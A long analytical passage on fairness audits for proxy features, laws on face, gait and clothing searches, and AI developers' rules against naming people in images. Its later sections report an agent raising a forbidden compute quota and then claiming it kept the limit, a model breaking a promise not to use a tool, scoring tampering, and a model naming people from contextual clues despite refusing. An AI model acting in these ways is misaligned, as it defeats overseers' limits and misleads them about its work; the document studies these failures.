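Weerts and colleagues find the same effect in the census data that Datta and colleagues used. Relationship status and sex have an overall score of only 0.271, but 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men. They recommend searching for subgroups in which the link is nearly perfect, but a search through enough subgroups will find some by chance. All 23 people from Laos in the data were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to prove much. The Court has also held that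 a person's country of birth doesn't settle their ethnic origin.

Features that reveal little separately can also predict a protected trait when combined. If a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year, for example, its former pupils over a certain age are all men. To detect such combinations, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model of the same type as the one under audit to predict the protected trait from the features.

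To test for proxy use, they suggest changing the suspected feature and checking whether the person's result changes. This is simple for a word in a CV but much harder for a photograph, because skin colour is spread over thousands of pixels and the auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour. They also warn developers not to treat passing the tests as proof that a model doesn't discriminate.

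Separating capacity from use helps with a ban on face identification. Almost any clear street footage has the capacity to identify people, so a rule based on capacity alone would cover nearly every camera. Basing the rule on use would limit it to programs that act on that capacity, and a regulator would need a way to prove that they do.

### Large neural networks

The 2017 method does not extend to pixels or language. A deep network is a program and could be written in the form the detector requires, but Datta and colleagues say the result would be prohibitively large. A single number inside a network also seldom corresponds to an idea that a person could judge.

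The most direct extension covers a much simpler type of model. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, study models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A component of such a model keeps any fraction, from none to all, of each weighted input:

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_n X_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

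Association is the squared correlation between $P$ and $Z$, and influence is the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of the model's output. With these measures, finding a proxy becomes a geometric problem that standard software can solve quickly without trying every grouping. This fast method never misses a proxy, but it can raise false alarms. An auditor can also exempt one input that the company has good reason to use. In one of two predictive-policing datasets, exempting that input made the strongest remaining proxy much weaker, which suggests that the input accounted for most of the problem.

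Researchers have developed rougher counterparts for language models. They look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait such as race, usually by comparing the numbers for texts associated with different groups. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) remove an input's existing component along that direction, push the numbers by varying amounts towards one group or the other, and record how steeply the output changes. This resembles the influence measure, except that they push the numbers to chosen points instead of swapping in another person's values.

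Changing a model's internal representation of race revealed dependence on race that ordinary tests had missed. When Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had to convict or acquit defendants from a transcript of their speech, changing the dialect moved its conviction rate by less than three percentage points. Pushing the model from the white to the Black end of an internal direction representing race showed a sensitivity of about 20 points, but a direction derived from different texts gave less than five. When the prompt named the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers less often, by almost 15 points. Depending on the method, an auditor could therefore report a large bias against Black speakers, a large bias in their favor, or a small bias.

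Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models that screen job applicants. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Models also inferred race when a CV mentioned a historically Black college, Howard University or Morehouse College, instead of Georgetown or Emory. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where changing only those signals flipped one model's decision.

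Karvonen and Marks then fixed the network's position along the race and gender directions halfway between the groups, much as the 2017 repair program replaces an expression with a constant. This change reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every test, including those that used colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for the worst-affected model.

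These methods may miss some proxies, whereas the detector is guaranteed to find every proxy that fits its definition. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) identified individual neurons associated with race and ethnicity, but biased behaviour persisted after the researchers reversed the sign of the most active ones. Kim and colleagues found with chest X-rays that a network can also represent a trait in a form that no single direction captures.

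Experiments on race and gender typically reduce the trait to a single direction between two groups, but no single direction separates 100,000 people, so identity needs a different test of influence. An auditor of the transit program could take two passengers who behave identically at the barrier, one of whom has jumped it before, and swap the network's internal numbers for them, one layer at a time. If the predictions swap too, the program is responding to something other than the passengers' behaviour. Swapping their coats, as in the jacket test from the previous section, would then show whether the prediction depends on the coat or the person.

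## How existing laws define the forbidden function

An audit can show that a program recognises people by their coats or their walk, but whether that breaks a law depends on how the law describes what it forbids. Legislators wrote many of the limits on face recognition before searches by clothing became common. Three searches for the same man help to compare these laws. In the first, police look through recorded video for his green jacket. In the second, software looks for his walk. In the third, officers ask which phones or cars were near two places on the days he visited them.

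### San Francisco: software that works from the face

In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. The San Francisco Administrative Code defines the technology as an at least partly automated process that "assists in identifying or verifying an individual based on an individual's ...", a definition that covers none of the three searches.

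The jacket search comes closest to meeting the legal definition, because re-identification software usually works from pictures that include the head. A lawyer could argue that the process is then partly "based on" the face. The police could try to avoid this argument by blurring every head before the search.

The definition did not cover the jacket search, which can be used to follow a stranger through a crowd. It did cover work phones that unlock when they recognise their owner's face, because it included verifying as well as identifying. Nobody had meant to ban these phones, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended the ban later in 2019 to deal with the problem.

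The same chapter of the code gives the city some control over the jacket search, because it requires departments to get the Board's approval for surveillance technology in general, including tools that collect visual or location information about individuals. But voters loosened this rule for the police in 2024. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, the police can start using a new tool, submit a policy for it within a year, and keep using it unless the Board votes the policy down. Some police cameras and drones are exempt from the chapter, so if a company sold clothing search as an upgrade to those cameras, the city would first have to decide whether the upgrade needed approval.

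### Getting the match from somebody else

Police can also get round a ban by having another organisation run the face search. This differs from reconstruction because somebody still compares faces, but outside the ban's reach. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reviewed 17 local bans in 2021 and found six cities where officials said police could still receive results this way.

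City bans differ in which outside sources of face recognition police may use. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology run by other government bodies, and a council member who voted for it under protest said, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Madison, officers could use face recognition that businesses provided. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, could accept results from other law enforcement agencies but not from businesses. In nearby Northampton, the police chief said both sources were allowed, but Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's law forbids spending any resources on face recognition, including staff time, and contains no exception.

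San Francisco had tried to close this gap by making its ban also cover information obtained from face recognition. A case in September 2020 tested this clause. Police had circulated a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun, and a regional intelligence centre outside the city's jurisdiction ran it through face-matching software and sent back a name. City officials insisted that the ban prevented police from using the name. The police said several officers had already recognised the man, but a spokesman told The Markup that the department would not be able to use such identifications in future.

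Such a clause doesn't affect the jacket search, because its results don't come from face recognition. The clause would matter if the police followed the man's jacket and asked another agency to name him once he faced a camera. San Francisco's police couldn't use the name, but they could keep the record of his route and identify him by a number plate instead.

Portland, Oregon, extended its face recognition ban beyond police to private businesses open to the public, such as restaurants and shops. According to The Markup, Amazon lobbied the city for the first time over the measure. The wider ban reduces the number of outsiders who can run a face search, but those it covers can still use attributes other than the face.

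### American definitions built on the body

Other drafters have started from the body instead of the face. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy act does this with a closed list. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, a biometric identifier is a scan of the retina, iris, hand or face, a fingerprint or a voiceprint. The act expressly excludes photographs, writing samples, tattoo descriptions and physical descriptions "such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". Companies need people's written consent to collect biometric identifiers, so the act sets a condition on use rather than a ban. It doesn't bind state or local government.

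All three searches fall outside the list, including the search by gait. Because the act excludes writing samples, it also barely covers matching anonymous accounts by what people write. In 2024 the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769* revised the definitions section but kept the list and the exclusions.

One argument for Illinois's choice is that a physical description seldom identifies anyone by itself. In the invented town of 100,000 from an earlier section, 125 other people matched on sex, height, build and hair. Legislators were also concerned that nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint, and a thief gains nothing comparable from knowing someone's height. But the act excludes physical descriptions no matter how many a company combines, and information derived from an excluded item isn't biometric information either. A shop could therefore combine height, build, hair, coat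 and bag into a record that fits one customer without needing consent under this act.

California's AB 1215 went further. From 2020 until it lapsed at the start of 2023, it barred police from using face recognition "or other biometric surveillance" on footage from officers' cameras. It defined biometric data as physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics that can establish someone's identity, alone or combined with each other or with other information. This definition covers gait, and probably also build and skin tone when a program uses them together with clothing. Veritone says its algorithm combines skin tone with clothing in this way.

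AB 1215 also covered software that generated information about "a known or unknown individual" from biometric data, so a program that linked sightings of a stranger by his build could have broken the law without naming him. The law would not have covered a search based only on his jacket, because a jacket isn't a characteristic of the body. It also applied only to police body cameras and similar devices, so it did not cover searches of a shop's security footage. Veritone launched its tracking program in October 2022, less than three months before the law expired, and nobody seems to have tested in court whether the law covered it.

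In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers after false matches. The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also defined biometric information more broadly, to include descriptions of a person's body and characteristic movements such as gait. Rite Aid could use other systems that relied on this information only if it assessed and tested them, told customers about them, and stopped using any whose risks it couldn't control.

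The order would therefore have allowed a search by gait with safeguards. The same would have applied to a jacket search if the software also used build, but the order would not have covered a search by jacket alone. An order against one company has limited reach, and Rite Aid closed its remaining stores in 2025. But the two levels suit a regulator mainly worried about false accusations, because the second requires a check of how well a substitute works instead of treating anything other than a face as safe.

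Congress has not passed a general limit on face recognition. The best-known proposal, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, first introduced in 2020, would stop federal agencies from using face recognition and other remote biometric recognition, which it describes as recognition by gait or "other immutable characteristic" observed from a distance. That wording would let police recognise people by their jackets, since a person can take one off, but there would be room to dispute whether weight and hair colour, which change slowly, are immutable. A narrower bill from February 2026, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, would apply to immigration agencies and also names other biometric technology.

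### The European Union: biometric data compared with a database

The EU's AI Act bans "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. It defines each part of that phrase, and the ban covers only searches that meet every definition.

The data must be biometric, meaning that it results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This definition is wider than the one in EU data protection law, which also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The system must then establish the person's identity by comparing that data with biometric data in a database. The Act's explanatory recitals list body shape, posture, gait, face, voice and heart rate as examples of features such a system might use.

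The gait search therefore qualifies if it compares the man's walk with stored examples. The jacket search doesn't, unless the software also relies on his body. Even then, it is unclear whether unnamed pictures from other cameras count as the database, or whether the database must contain people whose identity somebody already knows. On the first reading the Act covers linking pictures of the same unnamed person, and on the second it covers only identification in the narrow sense. The word "identity" favours the second reading, but the collection includes a known person as soon as an officer names someone in it.

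The ban also covers only identification that happens without significant delay. The definition includes "limited short delays", expressly to stop police from evading the ban by waiting a moment, but the drafters considered no other form of evasion here. Police who used face identification to search yesterday's recordings would be outside the ban, though the Act treats such systems as high-risk. The Act requires authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for many of these searches, and forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime.

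In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025.

The exceptions allow police to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate people suspected of listed serious crimes. Police need prior authorisation, except in an emergency, and a member state must first pass its own law allowing the practice. In an interview in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*, O'Sullivan (2026) reported that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had recently reached the same conclusion about national legislation.

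The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinions and some other sensitive traits. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, say that sorting people by their clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, is not biometric categorisation. The ban would therefore cover a camera that guessed religion from faces but not one that guessed it from headscarves, though the second would probably be more accurate. Other laws, including data protection law, may still forbid the second.

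### France: a list of permitted uses

France allowed police and transport operators to analyse video automatically for the 2024 Olympics. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 authorised this as an experiment at sporting, cultural and recreational events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The software may not use any biometric identification system, process any biometric data or apply any face recognition technique. The article also forbids automated links to other systems that hold personal data.

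A decree that August listed eight things the software may detect:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- someone entering a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

The list makes much of the argument about clothing unnecessary. Finding a man in a green jacket isn't among the eight listed uses, so the experiment doesn't permit it, whether or not a jacket counts as biometric data. The ban on automated links also forbids the software from looking up the owner of a car he gets into.

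Campaigners still say that the software breaks the rule that governs it. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net argues that a program can't detect someone falling, or walking the wrong way, without isolating that person's body and analysing its movements, which are physical and behavioural characteristics. The government says the software looks for events and doesn't identify anyone. The data protection authority, the CNIL, had made a similar distinction in a 2022 paper on "augmented" cameras. It considers data biometric when the data concerns a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics and is processed to identify that person uniquely.

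Both sides can be right about what the software does, because they disagree about which part of the definition matters. To notice a fall, the software has to follow a body for a few seconds, which is a very small-scale form of linking. Under the data protection definition, the resulting data is biometric only if it could single the person out. Under the AI Act's wider definition, the movement data probably is biometric, but the software isn't performing biometric identification because it doesn't try to establish who fell. If a French court read "any biometric data" in the wider sense, several of the eight permitted uses would be hard to carry out lawfully.

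The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. In 2026 the law on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps extended the experiment to the end of 2027. The scheme still prohibits biometric identification.

The ban in the Olympic law applies to live cameras, and different rules govern French investigators who search recorded video after a crime. The national police had used BriefCam, a program that can filter footage by features such as clothing and also offers face recognition. In December 2024 the CNIL formally ordered the interior ministry to make its use of the program comply with the law.

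### Britain asks about jackets

The British government has, unusually, asked the public whether a law on face recognition should cover clothing. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework*, opened in December 2025, sorted police tools into three kinds. Biometric tools match features such as fingerprints, DNA and faces. Inferential tools look for emotions or actions, such as pacing at a known suicide spot. Object recognition tools match hats, bags and vehicles.

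The Home Office's example of the last kind is almost identical to the jacket search. Police go through hundreds of hours of recorded video from a high street to work out a wanted man's route from the colour and style of his jacket. The category is named after the object, which obscures the search's similarity to face recognition, since its purpose is to follow a person.

The consultation's third question was whether the new law should apply to technology that can identify someone's clothing, belongings or "things that they use (e.g. a vehicle)". Including vehicles would cover part of the location search, but not phone records. Gait counted as biometric, because the paper gave the way people walk as an example of a characteristic that can identify them. Privacy International (2026) complained that the framework's scope was unclear and that it did not mention gait analysis or iris recognition.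 The paper mentions both, but only in passing, and gait isn't in its table of examples.

Elsewhere the same paper gives object recognition less weight. It says police use of "biometric and inferential technology" should always be necessary and proportionate, and lists what officials should weigh when judging whether those two kinds of technology interfere too much with privacy. That sentence doesn't mention object recognition. One reason may be that the Home Office describes object recognition tools as not using biometric data, which is doubtful in practice. UK law defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics that "allows or confirms the unique identification" of someone. A search for a man in a jacket may also match his height and build, and whether those matches are biometric depends on how well they single him out, which varies with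 the crowd.

Several respondents wanted the wider scope. The Local Government Association answered yes to the question about clothing. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, argued that the framework should cover any tool used for policing that identifies, classifies, matches, monitors, infers information about or profiles people, whatever technology it uses. The jacket search matches and monitors people, so it would be covered whether or not a jacket is biometric. The definition would also cover a spreadsheet that sorts witnesses by district. It would work best with obligations that grow with the intrusion, because otherwise police would need the same paperwork for a spreadsheet as for a city-wide search.

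Others focused on how the law should change over time. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposed that an act of Parliament set the general rules and safeguards, with secondary legislation supplying the detail. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, wrote in the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection law must remain central. That law already applies to the jacket search, since footage of a man the police are trying to find is personal data even if his jacket isn't biometric. Liberty, a civil-liberties group, objected that the consultation did not ask whether police should use these technologies at all.

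EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. The government published its decision on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", covering police and other public bodies. An independent body will monitor compliance and enforce standards.

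The phrase "similar technologies" could cover the jacket search, because the consultation used almost the same words before discussing technologies that recognise bags, shoes and jackets. The response also refers to supporting police adoption of "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies", and "overt surveillance technologies" would cover a clothing search. Unlike a policy document, though, a statute has to specify what it applies to. The government plans to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not laid before Parliament by mid-November. The definitions in that bill will determine whether the framework covers clothing searches in England and Wales.

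Some of the announced powers would help against a substitute for facial recognition if the bill covers it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that the new watchdog will oversee current and future technologies, and could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force from using one. It also promises that any technology the police use will be independently tested for bias by age, gender or race. Police would follow a new statutory code, and businesses a separate one.

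William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He said it was essential that Parliament could add technologies later, because video analytics will "radically evolve" what ordinary cameras can do. He also listed what the government had not yet explained, including how it will measure necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether a particular technology is acceptable. Who decides matters most for clothing searches. If the bill leaves that decision to the new body, the body could regulate these searches without waiting for a new act, but it could also decide that they don't need regulation.

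The bill will not apply in Scotland, where Police Scotland wants to test BriefCam for three months on cameras around Marischal College in Aberdeen. O'Sullivan reports that the software can recognise faces, but that the proposal excludes this function and uses "object" matching to speed up searches of recorded video. Webster told him that, without an act of Parliament, Police Scotland would decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate use of live face recognition. The force would still have to follow data protection and human rights law and go through a review process run by its oversight body. Because BriefCam offers both face recognition and object matching, the restriction depends entirely on which features officers are allowed to switch on.

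### Which searches each law reaches

The table shows how each rule applies to the three searches. "Clothing" means a search that uses only clothes and bags. If the software also uses height, build or skin tone, the answer under "Gait" often applies instead.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Clothing | Gait | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban | City departments | Not banned, but new tools generally need approval | Same as clothing | Same as clothing |
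| Illinois biometric privacy act | Private companies | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's AB 1215 (lapsed in 2023) | Police using officers' cameras | Not covered | Banned | Not covered |
| FTC's Rite Aid order | One pharmacy chain | Not covered | Allowed with safeguards | Not covered |
| US moratorium bill (not passed) | Federal agencies | Not covered | Would be banned | Not covered |
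| EU ban on live biometric identification | Police in public places | Not covered | Banned if live and matched against stored data, with exceptions | Not covered |
| France's video experiment | Police and transport operators at high-risk events | Not among the permitted uses | Banned | Not among the permitted uses, and no automated links to other data |
| Planned UK framework | Police and some other public bodies in England and Wales | Depends on the bill | Probably covered | Cars depend on the bill, like clothing |

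Among the laws already in force, only rules that require permission control a search based purely on clothing. San Francisco requires approval for surveillance tools in general, with delays and exemptions for the police, and France allows only the uses on its list. Neither had to define clothing to cover such a search. Definitions based on the body cover gait better than San Francisco's ban does, but a vendor can avoid them by removing bodily features from its software. Because clothes usually distinguish people better than their bodies do over a single afternoon, the software would lose much less of its ability to tell people apart than lawmakers intended.

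## When the rule is given to the AI model itself

The companies that make general-purpose AI models also forbid face identification in the terms that customers accept, and some train their models to refuse it. Terms work much like a law, because somebody has to notice a breach and act on it. A trained refusal takes effect as soon as a user asks, but no person interprets the rule at that point, so the result depends on what the model learned in training.

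### What the developers forbid

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or carry out real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. The second ban closely follows the wording of the EU's AI Act and has the same gaps, because it doesn't cover searches of recorded footage or searches by clothing. Customers also may not monitor or profile people's private information without their authorisation. Any law enforcement use needs OpenAI's approval, so a police force would need it even to have a GPT model look for a green jacket.

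Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its Claude models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company terms, quotes the April 2026 version on its page *Anthropic Usage Policy*. That version forbids accessing private information, including biometric data and facial recognition, without permission. An older version banned a purpose. It forbade businesses to covertly track, target or report on people's identity and listed face recognition as one example, so it would also have covered covert tracking by clothes. In its *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic says it still restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. Google's policy on generative AI, as of December 2024, also forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent, whatever the method.

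The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids models from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online (OpenAI, 2025). The privacy rule doesn't mention faces. What counts as private depends partly on context, so a model may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. In one example, a user wants contact details for everyone at a company. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model collects names from a professional network, guesses the email addresses and tests which ones work, even though each step uses ordinary material. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes they list don't concern privacy.

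OpenAI states its rule on faces in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic puts its rule in the technical documentation for image input, which says that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images". The table compares how the wording of these rules applies to four ways of finding a person's name.

| Rule for the model | From the face | From a caption or name badge | From the surroundings | From writing style |
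|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's refusals for images | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
| OpenAI's Model Spec on privacy | Depends on context | Depends on context | Depends on context | Depends on context |
| Anthropic's image documentation | Forbidden | Forbidden if read literally | Forbidden if read literally | Not covered |

An earlier instruction to Claude was more detailed. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a passage telling Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind" and never to name anyone in an image that contained a human face. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person but not confirm that the image showed them. Read literally, the instruction barred Claude from naming someone even by reading their badge, but only if a face was visible.

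### What the published tests measure

These models can learn to recognise faces without anyone deliberately adding that function. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because its training data included many pictures of them. The training data served as a face gallery for these people, but GPT-4 couldn't recognise people with few pictures online.

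OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how the company restricted the model's ability to identify people before releasing image input widely. It trained the model to refuse requests to say who is in a picture or whether two pictures show the same person. Unlike many laws, the rule therefore covered linking as well as identification. OpenAI tested it with pictures of celebrities and members of Congress, and used its own employees to represent private individuals. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its rate of correct identifications fell to zero.

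The restriction disadvantaged blind people. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, had built the model into an app that described users' photographs. By September 2023, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves in public. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces and people without naming them. It left open whether a model should name a public figure such as Alan Turing from a picture, and whether blind users should get special treatment.

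OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that the model should refuse to identify a speaker by voice but may use what the speaker says. For example, if somebody recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model can name Abraham Lincoln as the source. According to ConductAtlas, the released model correctly refused 98% of the time, up from 83% for an early version.

The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, two later OpenAI models, gives both a perfect score for refusing to identify people in ordinary tests. In tests with prompts meant to get round the refusal, o3 scored 0.95 and o4-mini 0.88, against 0.77 for the older o1. The passage on image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention identifying people.

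A perfect score here means the model reliably declines when someone asks it to name a person in a picture. We can learn little from it about how often the model finds the name in other ways. OpenAI examined one of these in 2023, when it tested whether GPT-4V could tell where a photograph was taken. The model usually located the photograph no more precisely than the city, which OpenAI found somewhat reassuring. But GPT-4V's successors can crop a picture, enlarge a street sign and search the web.

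*Contextual Identity Laundering*, a 2026 post by a Claude user on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test of such a model. The user showed Claude Opus 4.6 five photographs of public figures and asked who they were. Three contained clues such as distinctive tattoos, a conference setting or a companion's printed T-shirt. The post reports that the model produced a name for all three, once in its answer and twice only in the displayed summary of its reasoning, while the answer itself was a refusal. It produced no name for the two photographs without such clues.

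Five photographs of public figures are weak evidence, and the user didn't test the same picture with and without its clues. Tattoos are also a feature of the body, though not of the face. Still, the result fits what Lermen and colleagues found with text, where models identified people from ordinary details. In one conversation, the model's refusals also cited first a lack of ability and then a policy. A user who believed the first explanation would misunderstand the safeguard.

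### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, and others argued on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas, that such substitutions are predictable. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is human happiness. As the system becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When its programmers add a penalty for that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it starts designing a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so. Each time the programmers exclude a plan they have seen, the system moves to a similar one they haven't excluded.

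Write $U_i(x)$ for how highly the system rates option $x$ after $i$ corrections. The programmers add a penalty $P_i$, which is large for the behaviour they have just forbidden and zero for everything else:

$$U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - P_i(x)$$

The system then chooses the option with the highest new rating. Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why that option is likely to resemble the old one. The system was attempting the forbidden behaviour because it rated that behaviour highly, so it probably rates similar behaviour highly too.

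Suppose an AI system estimates its chance of correctly naming someone in a photograph by each available method. In one photograph, the face gives a 95% chance, and a tattoo and an event sign together give 80%, so forbidding use of the face lowers the system's chance by only 15 points. In a photograph with no tattoo or sign, the system can only guess, and the same rule lowers its chance by 92 points, to 3%. The protection therefore depends on the best method still allowed, which the person who wrote the rule may never have considered.

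The argument holds only if the model still has its goal after the prohibition, searches widely enough to find alternatives, and is given a prohibition that names a specific case rather than the reason for the ban. Today's language models meet these conditions to different degrees.

A language model has no standing goal of identifying strangers, but a user's request gives it one, and a model trained to be helpful may keep trying after one method is blocked. According to the summary of Claude's reasoning for one photograph in the LessWrong test, it couldn't identify the man from the picture alone but could try to help from contextual clues. In a chat, the goal usually ends with the conversation. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can pursue a goal for longer. OpenAI's o3 card describes a test in which Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave an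 agent 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500 and later told an administrator that it had kept to the limit. It broke the rule rather than working around it, and Apollo had strongly prompted it to pursue its goal. But the test suggests that an agent can keep pursuing a goal after a rule forbids one way of reaching it.

Newer models seem to do this less often. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with the previous model. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

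Models have gained many more ways to identify a person in a photograph since 2023. GPT-4V, as OpenAI first described it, answered from the picture it was given. A model with web access can look up the conference where the photograph was taken, find a list of speakers and compare the person's T-shirt with those in somebody's online shop. Arbital contrasts noughts and crosses, where a programmer can check every square for one that works like the centre, with real settings where nobody can list all the substitutes. Identifying people from photographs is a problem of the second kind.

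Whether the prohibition names only an instance depends on the developer's wording and, more importantly, on the training examples. If a developer trains a model to refuse thousands of requests to name people in portraits, the model could learn "don't name anyone from their face" or "don't work out who a stranger is". Both rules give the right answer for every portrait, so the model's answers in training can't show which one it learned. The rules give different answers only when a picture contains another clue to the person's identity, such as a tattoo or an event sign. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges the general problem that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

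A developer could find out which rule a model had learned by testing four versions of each photograph: with the face and other clues, with only the face, with only the clues, and with neither. A model that had learned the narrow rule would refuse when shown only the face but still name people from the clues, while one that had learned the broader rule would refuse in every version.

### Can a model apply the reason?

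In Arbital's story, the programmers fail because they have to describe by hand everything they object to. Arbital compares this to the word "poisonous", which is simple for a person, though the set of molecules it covers is very hard to specify. A language model doesn't need such a list, because it has learned from human writing what people mean by privacy. It can probably recognise that naming a stranger from her tattoo has much the same effect as naming her from her face. If its developer explains that the aim is to protect strangers' anonymity, the model could apply that reason to ways of identifying people that nobody listed.

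Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the Arbital page that a system built to maximise something while avoiding a list of forbidden methods looked doomed, but he doubted that reasonable people would build one. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to maximise something. Events have supported both in part. Developers don't write a language model's goals as a formula with penalties, but they do train it to score well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of one test, for instance by making the clock record an implausibly short time.

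However, knowing a reason doesn't guarantee acting on it. Apollo also told o3 that it would get administrator rights only if it promised not to use a certain tool. The model understood the promise and made it, but then used the tool when that helped with the task.

The developer also has to choose the reason for the rule. A model told to protect anonymity should refuse to trace a stranger through her friend's T-shirt, but could name a politician giving a public speech. A model told to prevent false identifications might accept a printed caption but reject a resemblance, even for the politician. The LessWrong report proposes something like the first approach. The model would use context when the picture clearly comes from a public event or the media, and would refuse when the request suggests harassment or tracking.

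That proposal requires the model to judge who is asking and why. One of the five requests came with a story about a trivia quiz, which the model could not check. OpenAI similarly writes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A human investigator could ask for a warrant or telephone the person concerned, but a model can't get the missing facts by reasoning better.

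### Rules against judgement

OpenAI gives this as one reason for writing detailed rules even for capable models. Specific guidance makes responses to similar requests more consistent and makes the model's behaviour easier for outsiders to understand. OpenAI also argues that intelligence doesn't settle questions of value. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where the limits lie, and nobody outside the company could debate them. Published rules also let users tell whether a behaviour is a fault or intended. The company compares its document to a constitution that also needs case law, and concedes that written rules won't capture everything that matters as models act more independently.

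Anthropic, by contrast, generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms, such as help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. But it argues that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that training a model to follow a rule rigidly where the rule does no good may lead the model to think worse of its own character.

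The two companies are closer on identifying people than these positions suggest. Anthropic's documentation flatly prohibits naming people in images. OpenAI lets no user or developer override its privacy rule, but applying the rule takes judgement because what is private depends on context.

A rule against naming faces is easier to check than a model's judgement. A tester can show a model 1,000 portraits and count how many it names. If it names none, the true failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below 0.3%. To check judgement, the tester needs the right answer for each case, and people will disagree about some of them. If two careful graders disagree on one case in ten, a gap of a few points between two models may reflect that disagreement more than any difference between the models. OpenAI tries to limit this problem by writing rules precise enough that a second reader can clearly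 tell whether an answer follows them, but it allows for judgement calls in borderline cases.

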